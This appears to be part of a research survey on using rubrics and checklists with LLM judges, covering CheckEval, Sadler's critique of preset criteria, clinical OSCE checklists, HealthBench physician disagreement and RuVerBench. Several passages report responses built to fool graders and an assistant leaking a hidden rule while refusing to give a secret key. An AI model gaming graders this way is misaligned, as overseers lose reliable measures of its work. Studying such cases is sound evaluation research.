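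Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) directly compared judging with and without checklists in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* They tested eight judges with six kinds of checklist, one made with TICK's prompt, and with no checklist. Without a checklist, the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. On pairs of answers from LLMBar, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist, and three did best with TICK's version. Using checklists only where a judge's repeated verdicts had been inconsistent made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist.

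When the same judges scored single answers from InFoBench, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. Noisy labels may be part of the reason. LLMBar's annotators agreed more than 90 percent of the time, while the correlation between InFoBench's expert ratings was 0.35 on the easy half and 0.52 on the hard half.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) designed *CheckEval* to produce one checklist for a whole dataset. People first split each dimension of quality into parts, dividing fluency, for example, into formatting, grammar, completeness and readability. Lee and colleagues had tried leaving this step to a model, but it confused dimensions such as coherence and fluency. After the split, they wrote a few seed questions by hand, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?"

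GPT-4o expands each seed question by adding questions from other angles (are all the sentences complete?) and more specific versions of the original (are proper nouns spelled correctly?). It then removes questions that repeat others, belong to another dimension, or don't indicate better writing when the answer is "yes". For SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, 15 seed questions grew to 113. The judge answers a group of questions in one call, and the score for each dimension is again the pass rate.

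### How much closer CheckEval came to human ratings

Lee and colleagues compared CheckEval with G-Eval, which asks only for a rating on a numerical scale, and SEEval, which asks for a brief explanation before the rating. Across twelve judges, the average rank correlation with people's ratings on SummEval was 0.40 for G-Eval and 0.48 for CheckEval. On Topical-Chat, which consists of replies in conversations, it was 0.48 for G-Eval and 0.55 for CheckEval.

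Most of the improvement came from judges that had used the rating scale badly. On SummEval, GPT-4o went from 0.32 to 0.50 and Llama 3.1 8B from 0.24 to 0.41, while GPT-4 Turbo only went from 0.51 to 0.52. Averaging the twelve judges separately for each dimension of SummEval shows another pattern:

| Dimension | Correlation with people, G-Eval → CheckEval | Agreement between judges (alpha), G-Eval → CheckEval |
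|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.44 → 0.57 | 0.08 → 0.42 |
| Consistency with the article | 0.48 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.30 |
| Fluency | 0.23 → 0.39 | 0.16 → 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.45 → 0.45 | 0.08 → 0.76 |

A summary is relevant if it picks out what matters in the article. With a checklist, the judges went from hardly agreeing with each other about relevance to agreeing strongly, but their scores got no closer to people's. The 26 relevance questions seem to define something that models can apply consistently but that isn't quite what the human raters meant. Dimensions still differ with a better judge. When Zhou and Tan re-ran CheckEval with GPT-5, its scores correlated with people's at 0.81 for fluency and only 0.54 for relevance.

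Some of the gain in agreement could come from the yes/no format alone. To check this, Lee and colleagues converted G-Eval's ratings to two values. For the three largest open models, agreement on SummEval rose from 0.05 to 0.32, still well below CheckEval's 0.67. The format explains part of the gap, and CheckEval's questions seem to explain the rest.

SEEval adds reasoning but no criteria, and it averaged 0.41 on SummEval, about the same as G-Eval. This fits the verifiability explanation. CheckEval gives its judge explicit criteria but has it write only yes or no. Lee and colleagues didn't test a checklist with written reasoning, so we can't tell from their results whether reasoning helps more when the criteria are explicit.

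### Checkability as a property of each criterion

TICK and CheckEval put every question to a language model, including those that a few lines of code could settle. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Huawei separate those questions from the rest. They build on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a fixed rule checks the model's final answer and the result becomes its reward. That method treats a whole task as either verifiable or not, but Yu and colleagues point out that many questions about images are partly verifiable. The final answer may be a number, while the steps leading to it have to be read and judged. They therefore classify each criterion in their rubrics, instead of the whole task, as verifiable or not, and check the two kinds differently.

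For a checkable criterion, a language model copies the relevant value from the answer, and a fixed rule compares it with the target. There are rules for text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, and points and boxes in an image. The model is not given the target, because it might copy that instead. Rubric writers also must not disguise a judgment as a value, for example by having the model report "true" if the answer "correctly says that the man in the red hat is left of the bicycle". For a fuzzy criterion, a judge compares the answer with a reference text and gives no, half or full credit. About 61 percent of the criteria in the data used to train and test the grading model were checkable.

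The fixed rule can change a response's score. One question about a diagram of a power station asks which component makes steam from coal and water, and the answer is the boiler. A deliberately evasive response discusses the "main heat exchange vessel" at length but never names the boiler. The extractor finds no answer to copy, so the response scores zero under the rule. A judge reading the same response gives it full credit because the description fits a boiler.

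Yu and colleagues tested this more widely with 1,000 deliberately bad answers. When the response avoided a final answer, the grader wrongly gave credit on 11.5 percent of criteria with the fixed rules and 15.1 percent without them. For responses designed to fool the grader, the figures were 18.0 and 21.2 percent. On ordinary answers, the rules made almost no difference to accuracy (95.0 percent with them, 95.3 without). Extraction remains a weak point, because a rule can compare two values correctly and still be given the wrong one. In the responses designed to fool it, the grader wrongly credited checkable criteria more often than fuzzy ones (21.4 percent against 13.7).

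In training, the full method beat ordinary verifiable rewards on all three datasets. Average scores over 15 benchmarks of visual mathematics, counting, charts and documents were 77.7 against 76.4, 78.1 against 76.4, and 78.2 against 77.4. The model scored 73.5 before training. The full method also changed how the scores were combined, so the two routes can't take credit for all of these gains. Since even the fuzzy criteria came with a reference text, the experiment provides little evidence about matters of taste.

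### Countable, evidenced and evaluative criteria

Suppose someone asks a model about a painkiller their doctor prescribed, and the rubric requires the reply to be under 200 words, name a side effect, and have a warm tone. All three criteria can be written as yes/no questions, but they differ in what determines the answer.

A program can check the word limit exactly, so there is no reason to ask a language model, which may miscount. Some countable criteria still need a decision about tolerance. For example, Furuhashi and colleagues examined a generated question about whether a letter has "approximately 250 words". Someone has to decide whether 220 is close enough, but after that there is nothing left to disagree about.

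The argument for checkability works well for criteria such as whether the reply names a side effect, because the evidence is in the text. The judge can quote "it may upset your stomach", and another grader can see exactly what the verdict is based on. Furuhashi and colleagues give the example of whether a response states that Mount Everest is 8,849 metres high. Graders can still disagree about borderline cases, such as whether "take it with food" implies a side effect, but the dispute is about one phrase, and a sentence added to the criterion can settle it for future cases.

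Warmth is evaluative, so two graders can agree on what a text contains and still disagree on whether it is warm. One may quote a sentence as evidence of warmth that the other calls gushing. Yes-or-no questions don't remove this disagreement. CheckEval's checklist for natural conversation includes questions about whether the tone is consistent and whether the message is "clear and easy to understand", and Furuhashi and colleagues found generated items about whether suggestions are "actionable and clear". To answer any of these, a grader still has to form an overall impression of one aspect of the text.

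One could split warmth further, into using the person's name, acknowledging their worry and offering to answer more questions. Each of these is easy to check, but they are only common signs of warmth. A form letter can include all three and still be cold, and a reply can be warm without any of them.

Defenders can answer that a narrow evaluative question still leaves less room for disagreement than a broad one. In one case in *JudgeProfile*, seven people split over which reply was better but all agreed on which was warmer. This supports the defenders, but it is only one case, and seeing which of two replies is warmer is easier than deciding whether a single reply is warm enough.

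Yu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that some kinds of criterion are harder to grade than others. Before training, their grading model agreed with the votes of stronger models on 91.5 percent of checkable criteria and 77.0 percent of fuzzy ones. Training narrowed the gap, raising the figures to 96.3 and 93.1 percent. The model would probably be less accurate on purely evaluative criteria, such as "the tone is warm", than on the fuzzy ones, because purely evaluative criteria come with no reference text to compare against.

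### From criteria to overall quality

Even if a judge got every criterion right, the total might not measure what people mean by quality. Lee and colleagues had three people apply the CheckEval questions to 20 summaries, and the resulting scores correlated with the original human ratings at 0.69. The judge model's mistakes can't explain why the correlation wasn't higher, because people answered the questions. Some of the gap is ordinary disagreement between raters, since different people gave the original ratings. The rest has to come from the questions or from adding up the answers.

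Valid criteria can move a judge's scores further from human scores. Furuhashi and colleagues removed questions one at a time from checklists that had this effect on a small judge model. In about 40 percent of cases, removing the question moved the judge back towards the human scores, though usually not by much. The researchers read a sample of these harmful questions and considered more than 85 percent of them usable. Most of the usable ones overlapped with criteria that people had written. The researchers conclude that the human ratings may be inconsistent. Another possibility is that the ratings were consistent but people gave those requirements little weight.

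Judging an answer part by part can also miss problems that are visible in the whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) tested two ways of judging how far a reference supports an answer: splitting the answer into separate claims, and applying a matching rubric to the whole answer. On one dataset, the holistic judges were 14.5 to 33 percentage points more accurate on partly supported answers. A likely reason is that a judge checking each claim can easily miss what the answer leaves out. On another dataset, however, splitting was at least as accurate for every judge.

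When scores on separate criteria are simply added up, extra detail can make up for a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues prevent this by marking some criteria as essential and giving zero reward to any answer that fails one of them or only partly meets two. This works when it is clear which criteria are essential, as it usually is when a question has a right answer. For a condolence letter, deciding which criteria are essential is much of the work of judging whether the letter is good.

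Lee and colleagues used a fifth of the SummEval data to learn how much each question should count. Compared with equal weights, the learned weights clearly helped one of the twelve judges and made most of the others slightly worse. If weighting isn't the main problem, the questions probably miss some aspect of quality, or how the parts of a summary work together.

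## The case that rubrics move the subjective judgment or lose it

In the food-truck example, Answer A won because someone had decided that the warning about savings was worth 9 points. A judge that applies the table correctly will always prefer A, but that decision was made before the judge read the answers. Critics make two independent complaints. The first is that rubrics only move the subjective choice from grading the answer to choosing, wording and weighting the criteria. The second is that some of what people value belongs to the answer as a whole, so a list of criteria loses it.

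### Choosing, weighting and wording

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) gives a simple example of the weighting problem, in which response A beats response B by 0.70 to 0.30 under one set of weights and loses by the same margin under another. This could happen if A meets only a safety criterion, B meets only a concision criterion, and the weights are 0.7 for safety and 0.3 for concision in the first case and reversed in the second. The rubric allows both sets of weights, and any in between, because it names the criteria without saying what to do when they conflict. A judge and a human grader may both pick A, but neither got that verdict from the rubric.

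Let a_j and b_j be 1 if A and B meet criterion j, and 0 if they don't. The rubric settles the comparison in A's favour only if

Σ_j w_j (a_j − b_j) > 0

for every set of weights w that the rubric allows. If it allows any positive weights, A has to meet every criterion that B meets and at least one more. Neither food-truck answer does that, since B misses the warning and A misses three of the smaller suggestions.

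Better reasoning helps a judge apply a rule, but *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* points out that it can't resolve a trade-off the rubric omits. This limits what the verifiability explanation can predict, because explicit criteria may give a reasoning judge more to check without settling the overall verdict.

Equal weights are also a choice, and they made Answer B win in the food-truck example. Overlapping criteria can distort the result too. In an example from *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a response that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one because the latter's recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Whoever wrote those criteria tripled the recommendation's weight, perhaps without noticing.

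The wording of a rubric may matter too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a probe given the rubric's text, but not the answer, could predict judges' verdicts better than chance. Some of this may be harmless, since a "no" verdict is easy to guess when a criterion requires something that answers rarely contain. The paper reports an association and doesn't claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

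People may not know their own criteria until they have judged some answers. This is a harder problem for defenders of rubrics than the earlier objections, which they could accept while recommending that experts choose the criteria carefully in advance.

### How criteria changed during grading

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, studied this with EvalGen, a tool they built to help developers write automatic checks for a model's output. GPT-4 suggests yes/no criteria, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. GPT-4 then writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for a judge model. Meanwhile the developer grades some outputs with a thumbs up or down, and EvalGen keeps the version of each check that best matches those grades.

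Nine people who built products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud as they worked. The outputs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, describe each in one sentence, and leave out hashtags. This task is much more definite than writing a condolence letter, and its criteria might seem obvious from the instructions.

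Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted items should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output containing an item that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call such changes "criteria drift".

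Every participant wanted to keep hashtags out of the output, but not all meant the same thing. One thought that if a tweet contained #Nike, the model shouldn't extract Nike at all. Another wanted Nike extracted without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the # character. It matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. Even if the two had agreed on every result the code returned, they could still have disagreed about whether it tested the right thing. The first participant only worked out the stricter meaning after grading several outputs.

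"I think it's hard to know until you see it," another participant said. One admitted to failing outputs that didn't seem bad, just to stay consistent with earlier grades. Asked at the end whether the checks matched their grades, the nine participants gave answers from 1 to 6 on a 7-point scale, averaging 3.8.

Shankar and colleagues observe that people need criteria to grade outputs, but discover those criteria through grading. A finished rubric is therefore partly a record of earlier holistic judgments. The judge model's task may be fully checkable, but only because a person has already made the subjective judgments.

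The researchers doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria with more time, because they changed their criteria in response to particular outputs, and a new model would produce different ones. The study can't resolve this because it observed only nine experienced developers, for one short session each and mostly on the same task. The two participants behind the proper-noun change may also have just lowered their standards to what the model could manage. Either way, they would have written a stricter rubric in advance than the one they ended up wanting.

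A separate test in the same paper compared EvalGen with SPADE, a tool that chooses criteria without human help. On 100 product descriptions, EvalGen's checks caught 73 percent of the bad ones and SPADE's caught 49 percent, while both wrongly failed 39 percent of the good ones. On information extracted from 84 medical calls, the two tools did equally well, each catching a third of the bad outputs. The researchers chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of them also decided which outputs were bad. So the advantage on product descriptions may only mean that a rubric works best for the people who wrote it, as one would expect if the objection is right.

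### Why write the choice down

Defenders of rubrics can reply that a holistic judge makes all the same choices without recording them, so a score of "7 out of 10" leaves nothing as specific to dispute. With a rubric, someone who thinks 9 points is too many for the savings warning can say so and propose 5. Both sides would then find that A wins either way, as the earlier calculation showed.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) similarly argues that when researchers improve judge models through training or longer reasoning, the models' standards usually stay embedded in their behaviour, whereas a rubric is a stable document that people can read and edit.

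In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), essays by language models beat students' essays by 18.35 points under a Korean writing rubric. Two criteria about form accounted for 44.7 percent of the gap. The total was also much more reliable than some of its component scores. Its intraclass correlation, a measure of how consistent raters' scores are, was 0.821, compared with 0.405 for creativity of content and 0.231 for natural Korean phrasing. A reader who cares most about creativity and phrasing therefore has good reason to distrust the total, and could not have learned this from an overall score alone.

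Separate verdicts can also help show where judge models disagree. Rao and Callison-Burch's two judges, grading AI research reports, agreed least on the least important criteria (a kappa of 0.48, against 0.57 and 0.53 at the two higher weights). But for the system that ranked first, the kappa on the most important criteria was only 0.31. A developer who wants to reword criteria or pay for expert grading could start with those criteria.

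This reply works only if somebody inspects the rubric and can get it changed. HealthBench has more than 48,000 criteria, and few people who quote its scores can have read many of them. Anyone who makes this reply also accepts that choosing criteria is subjective. They are defending the claim that a written standard is easier to argue about, which is weaker than the claim that rubrics make quality checkable, but much harder to refute.

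### What a list can miss

The other objection is that grading criterion by criterion can give a different result from judging the work as a whole, even if everyone agrees on the criteria and their weights. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) argues that this would change the grades of many pieces of university work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and performances, even if markers never made a mistake.

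Sadler begins with what academics told him about their marking. Some work strikes a marker as brilliant but can't get full marks because it isn't outstanding on every criterion. Other work does well on every criterion and still seems mediocre. Markers who trust their overall impression often adjust the separate marks until the total matches it. Sometimes they can name a quality that the list left out, but it can't officially affect the grade because the teacher has told students that only the listed criteria count.

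Such mismatches arise partly because any list of criteria leaves some out. Published essay rubrics usually have between 6 and 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have gone on. He thinks a longer list doesn't solve the problem, because people recognise some qualities that they can't put into words, and because the more finely a marker divides a work, the harder it is to combine the parts into an overall judgment.

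He proposes a strict test of whether a list is sufficient. The tester tries to find or write an outstanding piece of work that doesn't excel on every criterion, then tries to produce one that is clearly strong on every criterion but isn't good. The list passes only if both attempts fail. The condolence-letter checklist would probably fail both parts. Two sentences from an old friend might be the best letter the colleague receives, even though they offer no help. A letter could also meet all four criteria and still be mostly about the writer.

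Adding up the marks causes a further problem, because strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on any other. Sadler suggests that experienced markers may, without realising it, use other rules for at least some work. They might require a minimum level on every criterion, or let one exceptional strength decide the grade. The value of meeting one criterion may also depend on another. In symbols, if x_j is the mark on criterion j, quality might be closer to

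Σ_j w_j x_j + Σ_j<k v_jk x_j x_k

where v_jk is the extra value, positive or negative, of having criteria j and k together. An ordinary weighted rubric sets every v_jk to zero. For the condolence letter, that means a specific memory of the father earns the same credit in a cold letter as in a warm one. Six criteria have 15 such pairs, and Sadler counts more than 40 further combinations of three or more. Nobody is going to write weights for all of them.

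Sadler also reports that markers often agree on the overall grade while differing on the criteria, the same pattern as in the Korean essays. This is partly because many combinations of marks add up to the same middling total. With six yes/no criteria, there are 20 ways to score 3, and two graders can both give a 3 while disagreeing on all six.

Scores for separate criteria may not measure very separate things. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) tested language models as graders of writing by second-language learners. The models' overall scores correlated strongly with human scores for particular aspects of the writing, sometimes more strongly than the models' scores for those same aspects did. One explanation is that good writers tend to be good at several things at once, but the halo effect could also have influenced the human scores.

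Sadler's evidence is thin. He describes what markers told him but doesn't report how often it happens. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, complain that several critics rely on anecdote and personal experience, and that some have a narrow idea of what a rubric is. Sadler also admits that traditional holistic grading has a poor record. Markers become more lenient or more severe as they go through a pile, let the previous piece of work affect the next one, and show racial and gender bias. Since nobody has an independent measure of a work's true quality, a difference between the two grades doesn't show which one is wrong.

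### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical educators can test the objection more directly because they have information about candidates besides their exam scores, such as their years of training. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates perform a task at each of a series of stations. Examiners either tick off actions on a checklist or use a global rating scale to make broader judgments of how well the candidate did.

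Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in an OSCE-style test of surgical skill. Fifty-three surgery residents with one to six years of training performed simulated procedures at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon completed a checklist for the task and then a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating.

To measure how consistent the scores were from station to station, they used Cronbach's alpha, which is a different statistic from Krippendorff's:

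α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − Σ_i σ_i² / σ_T²)

Here k is the number of stations, σ_i² is the variance of the scores at station i, and σ_T² is the variance of the total scores. Alpha is high when residents who do well at one station also do well at the others. It was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for the global ratings given alone, and 0.89 for the global ratings given after a checklist.

The global ratings were also more closely related to the residents' level of training. Checklist scores explained 58 percent of the variation in level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71 percent. The pattern was very similar when the researchers used the scores to predict independent evaluations of the finished procedures. They concluded that completing a checklist first didn't make the global ratings more reliable or valid. In *Objective structured assessment of technical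 skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, a smaller study of 20 residents, global ratings distinguished between levels of training but checklists did not.

Later evidence is kinder to checklists. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales*, found 45 studies that had used both formats to assess the same skill in simulations, with 1,819 trainees in total. They pooled the reliability figures:

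| Measure | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Consistency across stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Consistency across items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Raters agreed with each other about equally well using either format. The two formats were usually similar at distinguishing levels of training, but when one did better, it was usually the global rating. The pooled correlation between the two scores was 0.76, so each explained about 58 percent of the variation in the other.

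Global ratings were more consistent partly because of how the studies were designed. Nearly all the studies with several stations used the same global scale throughout but a different checklist at each station. The figure for checklists' consistency across items comes from only four studies and is very uncertain. In 39 of the 45 studies, the same person completed both forms, so one score could have influenced the other. Regehr and colleagues avoided that problem by using a second surgeon who never saw the checklist.

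Ilgen and colleagues note that checklists may reward thoroughness over the actions that best reflect competence. They also warn that their results may not apply outside technical skills. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, a study of 144 residents, checklist scores correlated only weakly with global ratings (0.19). But that checklist was unreliable, so the low correlation may be due more to noise than to any quality the checklist missed.

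The yes/no format may cause some of the checklists' weaknesses. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, examiners used a checklist with a five-point scale for each item to assess heart scans that 45 physicians performed on a healthy person. This checklist distinguished between levels of expertise and was more reliable than the global rating.

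These studies support a moderate version of the objection. An expert's overall impression contains some information that a checklist lacks, but the checklist captures much of what matters. The advantage of an overall impression also depends on who gives it. The global ratings in Regehr's study came from qualified surgeons, while the general-purpose judge models in *Beyond Correctness* did only slightly better than guessing on creative writing. Asking such a model for its overall impression won't recover what the checklist missed.

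### Global criteria and consistent grading

Defenders of rubrics can answer Sadler by adding criteria about the whole, such as "the letter reads as though the writer knew him". The clinical research gives them some support, because most of its global ratings used structured scales. The global scales that Ilgen and colleagues reviewed had six items on average, and often used descriptions of observable behaviour to define points on the scale. A scale like that is a rubric in the sense used here. The studies mostly compared long lists of narrow yes/no criteria with short lists of broad, graded ones, so they are better evidence against narrow criteria than against rubrics.

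Sadler anticipates part of this reply, arguing that a criterion for overall quality double-counts whatever the other criteria already cover. Letting the judge choose the final score, as WildBench does, avoids the double counting but makes the last step holistic again. Global criteria can therefore account for qualities of the whole only if the judge still makes a subjective judgment.

The other reply is that explicit criteria make grading more consistent. Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of research on scoring rubrics is commonly cited for the claim that they increase reliability. *A review of rubric use in higher education* also reports that rubrics tend to lead raters to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, although the clarity of the language is a central concern for validity. This consistency benefits students whose grades would otherwise depend on who marked their essays.

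It doesn't answer Sadler, though, because his argument assumes that markers make no mistakes. Graders can become more consistent by all ignoring the same thing, as judge models may have done with CheckEval's questions about relevance.

### What each objection predicts

If the subjective choice has moved into the rubric, results should depend on who writes it. Suppose several people write rubrics for the same prompts, and one judge applies them all to the same answers. The winning answer should often change with the rubric. If criteria drift is common, it should also change between rubrics one person writes before and after reading the answers. If defenders are right that written choices are easier to contest and revise, the differences between writers should shrink after they compare and debate their rubrics.

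If lists of criteria miss qualities of the answer as a whole, judging every criterion correctly would still leave disagreement about which answer is better. When people answered CheckEval's questions themselves, their scores fit this prediction, but the scores can't settle the question because different people gave the overall ratings.

A cleaner test would have one person write the criteria and weights, mark the answers on every criterion, and separately say which answer they prefer. If the rubric has only moved the subjective judgment, it should pick that person's preferred answer about as often as they would pick it again on another day. If it picks that answer noticeably less often, the list of criteria or the way the marks are added up has lost part of the judgment, and a judge that reasons longer about each criterion won't recover it.

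## Do graders agree more on single criteria than on overall quality?

Comparing a rubric's winner with the answer a person prefers only makes sense if graders can agree on which criteria each answer meets. Defenders of rubrics expect graders to agree more often on "does the letter contain a specific memory of the father?" than on "how good is this letter?" If graders disagree about single criteria as much as about the whole letter, splitting the question hasn't made anything checkable. Counting matching verdicts isn't enough to show whether graders agree more on single criteria.

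### Why 90 percent agreement can mean very little

Suppose two graders, A and B, each give 100 verdicts on the same criteria, and most of the answers are good:

| | B says "met" | B says "not met" |
|---|---|---|
| A says "met" | 89 | 5 |
| A says "not met" | 5 | 1 |

They agree on 90 verdicts out of 100. But each of them says "met" 94 percent of the time, so they would agree nearly as often by luck:

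p_e = 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.8872

κ = (0.9000 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872) ≈ 0.11

At least one grader found a failure in 11 cases, but both graders found it in only one of them. If they had instead agreed on 45 "met" verdicts and 45 "not met" verdicts, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would be 0.80.

A low kappa doesn't prove the graders are careless, because when failures are this rare, a few verdicts change kappa a lot. If A and B had agreed on four more cases, two "met" and two "not met", kappa would have been 0.47.

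Medical benchmarks often report macro F1 instead. The F1 score for "met" is 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN), where TP counts the cases both graders call "met", and FP and FN count the disagreements in each direction. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". In the table above, these are 0.95 and 0.17, so macro F1 is 0.56. *LiveMedBench* (2026) and *ClinConsensus* both use it because raw agreement looks better than it should when most criteria are "met" or most are "not met". Macro F1 isn't corrected for chance, so guessing would score about 0.5.

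### How often physicians agree on HealthBench criteria

OpenAI had physicians check its HealthBench grader and gave some cases to more than one physician. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of the physicians' verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case consists of a conversation, a model's answer and one of the 34 consensus criteria. Nearly all cases went to exactly two physicians.

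The physicians disagreed in 22.5 percent of cases and marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.37. This is low for criteria that should be among the easiest to agree on, since they describe behaviour that physicians had strongly agreed was important. Physicians can evidently agree that an answer should ask for missing information and still disagree about whether a particular answer did so.

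According to Borgohain and Mariathas, OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1 as the grader. Agreement between the model and physicians ranged from 55 to 75 percent, as did agreement between physicians. These percentages are presumably macro F1 figures too, since raw agreement was higher. The grader therefore met the modest standard of doing about as well as another physician would have.

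The type of criterion made some difference. Physicians disagreed most about whether answers sought enough context (30.0 percent of cases), followed by emergency referrals (25.8 percent). They disagreed least about whether an answer expressed a suitable amount of uncertainty (19.2 percent). This order is hard to predict from how subjective the topics sound. Differences among the 34 criteria explained only 4 to 7 percent of the variation in disagreement.

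Borgohain and Mariathas also had three language models classify the criteria as factual, procedural or normative (requiring a value judgment). Physicians disagreed more on normative criteria, as critics of rubrics would predict, but the statistical model that included this feature explained only 1.2 percent of the variation. This is a weak test, because the language models disagreed about which criteria were normative. Claude classified 91 percent of them as normative, and Gemini 71 percent.

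Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 percent of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously phrased, compared with 13.2 percent where nothing was uncertain and 13.4 percent where only the medicine was uncertain. If a user asks about a dose without giving their age, graders have to guess what a good answer would be, and a more precise criterion may not help them. Even so, missing information accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation, so most of the disagreement remains unexplained.

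### Yes/no and graded verdicts in ResearchRubrics

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on reports from AI research assistants, which search the web and write long answers with citations. The benchmark has 101 prompts and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Nine experts and three judge models graded 303 reports, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied.

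Macro F1 between judges and experts was 0.53–0.57 with all three levels and rose to 0.72–0.76 when the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative.

Some of that rise occurs because graders are more likely to agree by chance when there are fewer levels. Guessing scores about 0.33 with three levels and 0.50 with two. On a scale where guessing is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the averages are roughly 0.32 with three levels and 0.46 with two, so the gain shrinks from about 19 points to 14. Merging two levels also hides some disagreements. If an expert says "partially" and the judge says "not satisfied", the merged scale counts them as agreeing even though their assessments still differ.

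Merging the levels didn't change the ranking of the three research assistants, but it lowered their scores. The leading system, from Google, fell from 0.677 to 0.615 because it no longer got partial credit for half-met criteria.

The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples in brackets raised yes/no agreement by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the criteria lowered it by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model changed the meaning or emphasis of the criteria. If so, the judge and the experts were applying different criteria, and the longer wording was more explicit but less faithful to what the original author wanted.

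Relative to the number of criteria, graders disagreed more often about citations and about combining information from several sources. It is easy to check whether a report cites a source for a claim, but whether the source is adequate is a matter of judgment. Graders disagreed no more than average about clarity, organisation and tone. That seems to favour the defenders, but these are counts of raw mismatches, which could be low just because most reports met those criteria.

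### Checking long agent outputs

When graders disagree, the criterion may be unclear, or one of them may have missed something. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RuVerBench, a benchmark that helps separate these causes by using criteria that people can apply consistently. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one criterion with one output to check. The outputs are research reports averaging 7,100 tokens and records of coding agents' work averaging 49,400 tokens.

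Two groups of people independently labelled every item and agreed on 90.4 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.81. The researchers then settled the disagreements. This kappa is much higher than HealthBench's 0.37, though the raw agreement rates differ by only 13 percentage points.

Peng and colleagues score the judges by balanced accuracy, for good reason. In the coding half, 698 of the 843 labels are "met", so a judge that always said "met" would be right 83 percent of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50. These are the results for three of the best judges:

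| Type of criterion | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research: format | 95.6 | 95.1 | 93.6 |
| Research: numbers | 93.8 | 93.3 | 91.9 |
| Research: logic | 95.7 | 86.4 | 91.2 |
| Research: facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 |
| Coding: requested task | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 |
| Coding: planning | 83.7 | 92.6 | 82.7 |
| Coding: use of tools | 90.3 | 89.7 | 81.8 |
| Coding: rules | 87.3 | 88.9 | 89.0 |

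The two groups of people averaged 94.5 on research and 90.5 on coding against the final labels, so the best judges came close to those averages. Format was easier to judge than logic or facts for most judges. Coding was harder than research overall, probably because the evidence for one criterion can be scattered over dozens of steps.

Peng and colleagues read the judges' explanations and found two common failures. One is partial satisfaction, where the judge accepts incomplete evidence as enough. With the condolence letter, a judge would do this if it accepted "he was a kind man" as a specific memory. The other is requirement expansion, where the judge adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain. A judge would do this if it rejected a real memory because the writer hadn't been there in person.

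A judge can also check the wrong thing. In a condensed example from the benchmark, the criterion is that a coding assistant avoids revealing its hidden instructions. A user asks for a secret key, and the assistant refuses but cites the hidden rule as its reason. The judge marks the criterion as met because the assistant didn't reveal the key.

Most errors were specific to one judge, which suggests that most were not caused by unclear criteria, which should lead different judges to the same errors. On average, the errors of the three judges in the table overlapped by only 16.1 percent on research and 20.6 percent on coding. If overlap means the criteria both judges got wrong as a percentage of those either got wrong, this is still more than chance would produce, so some criteria are hard for every judge. Two judges that each erred independently on 8 percent of criteria would overlap by about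 4 percent.

Taking the majority verdict from several runs of the same judge helped, but the gains mostly stopped after three to five votes. More votes can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Grading several criteria in one call did little harm on research reports, but on coding, every judge tested lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, often by 10 points or more.

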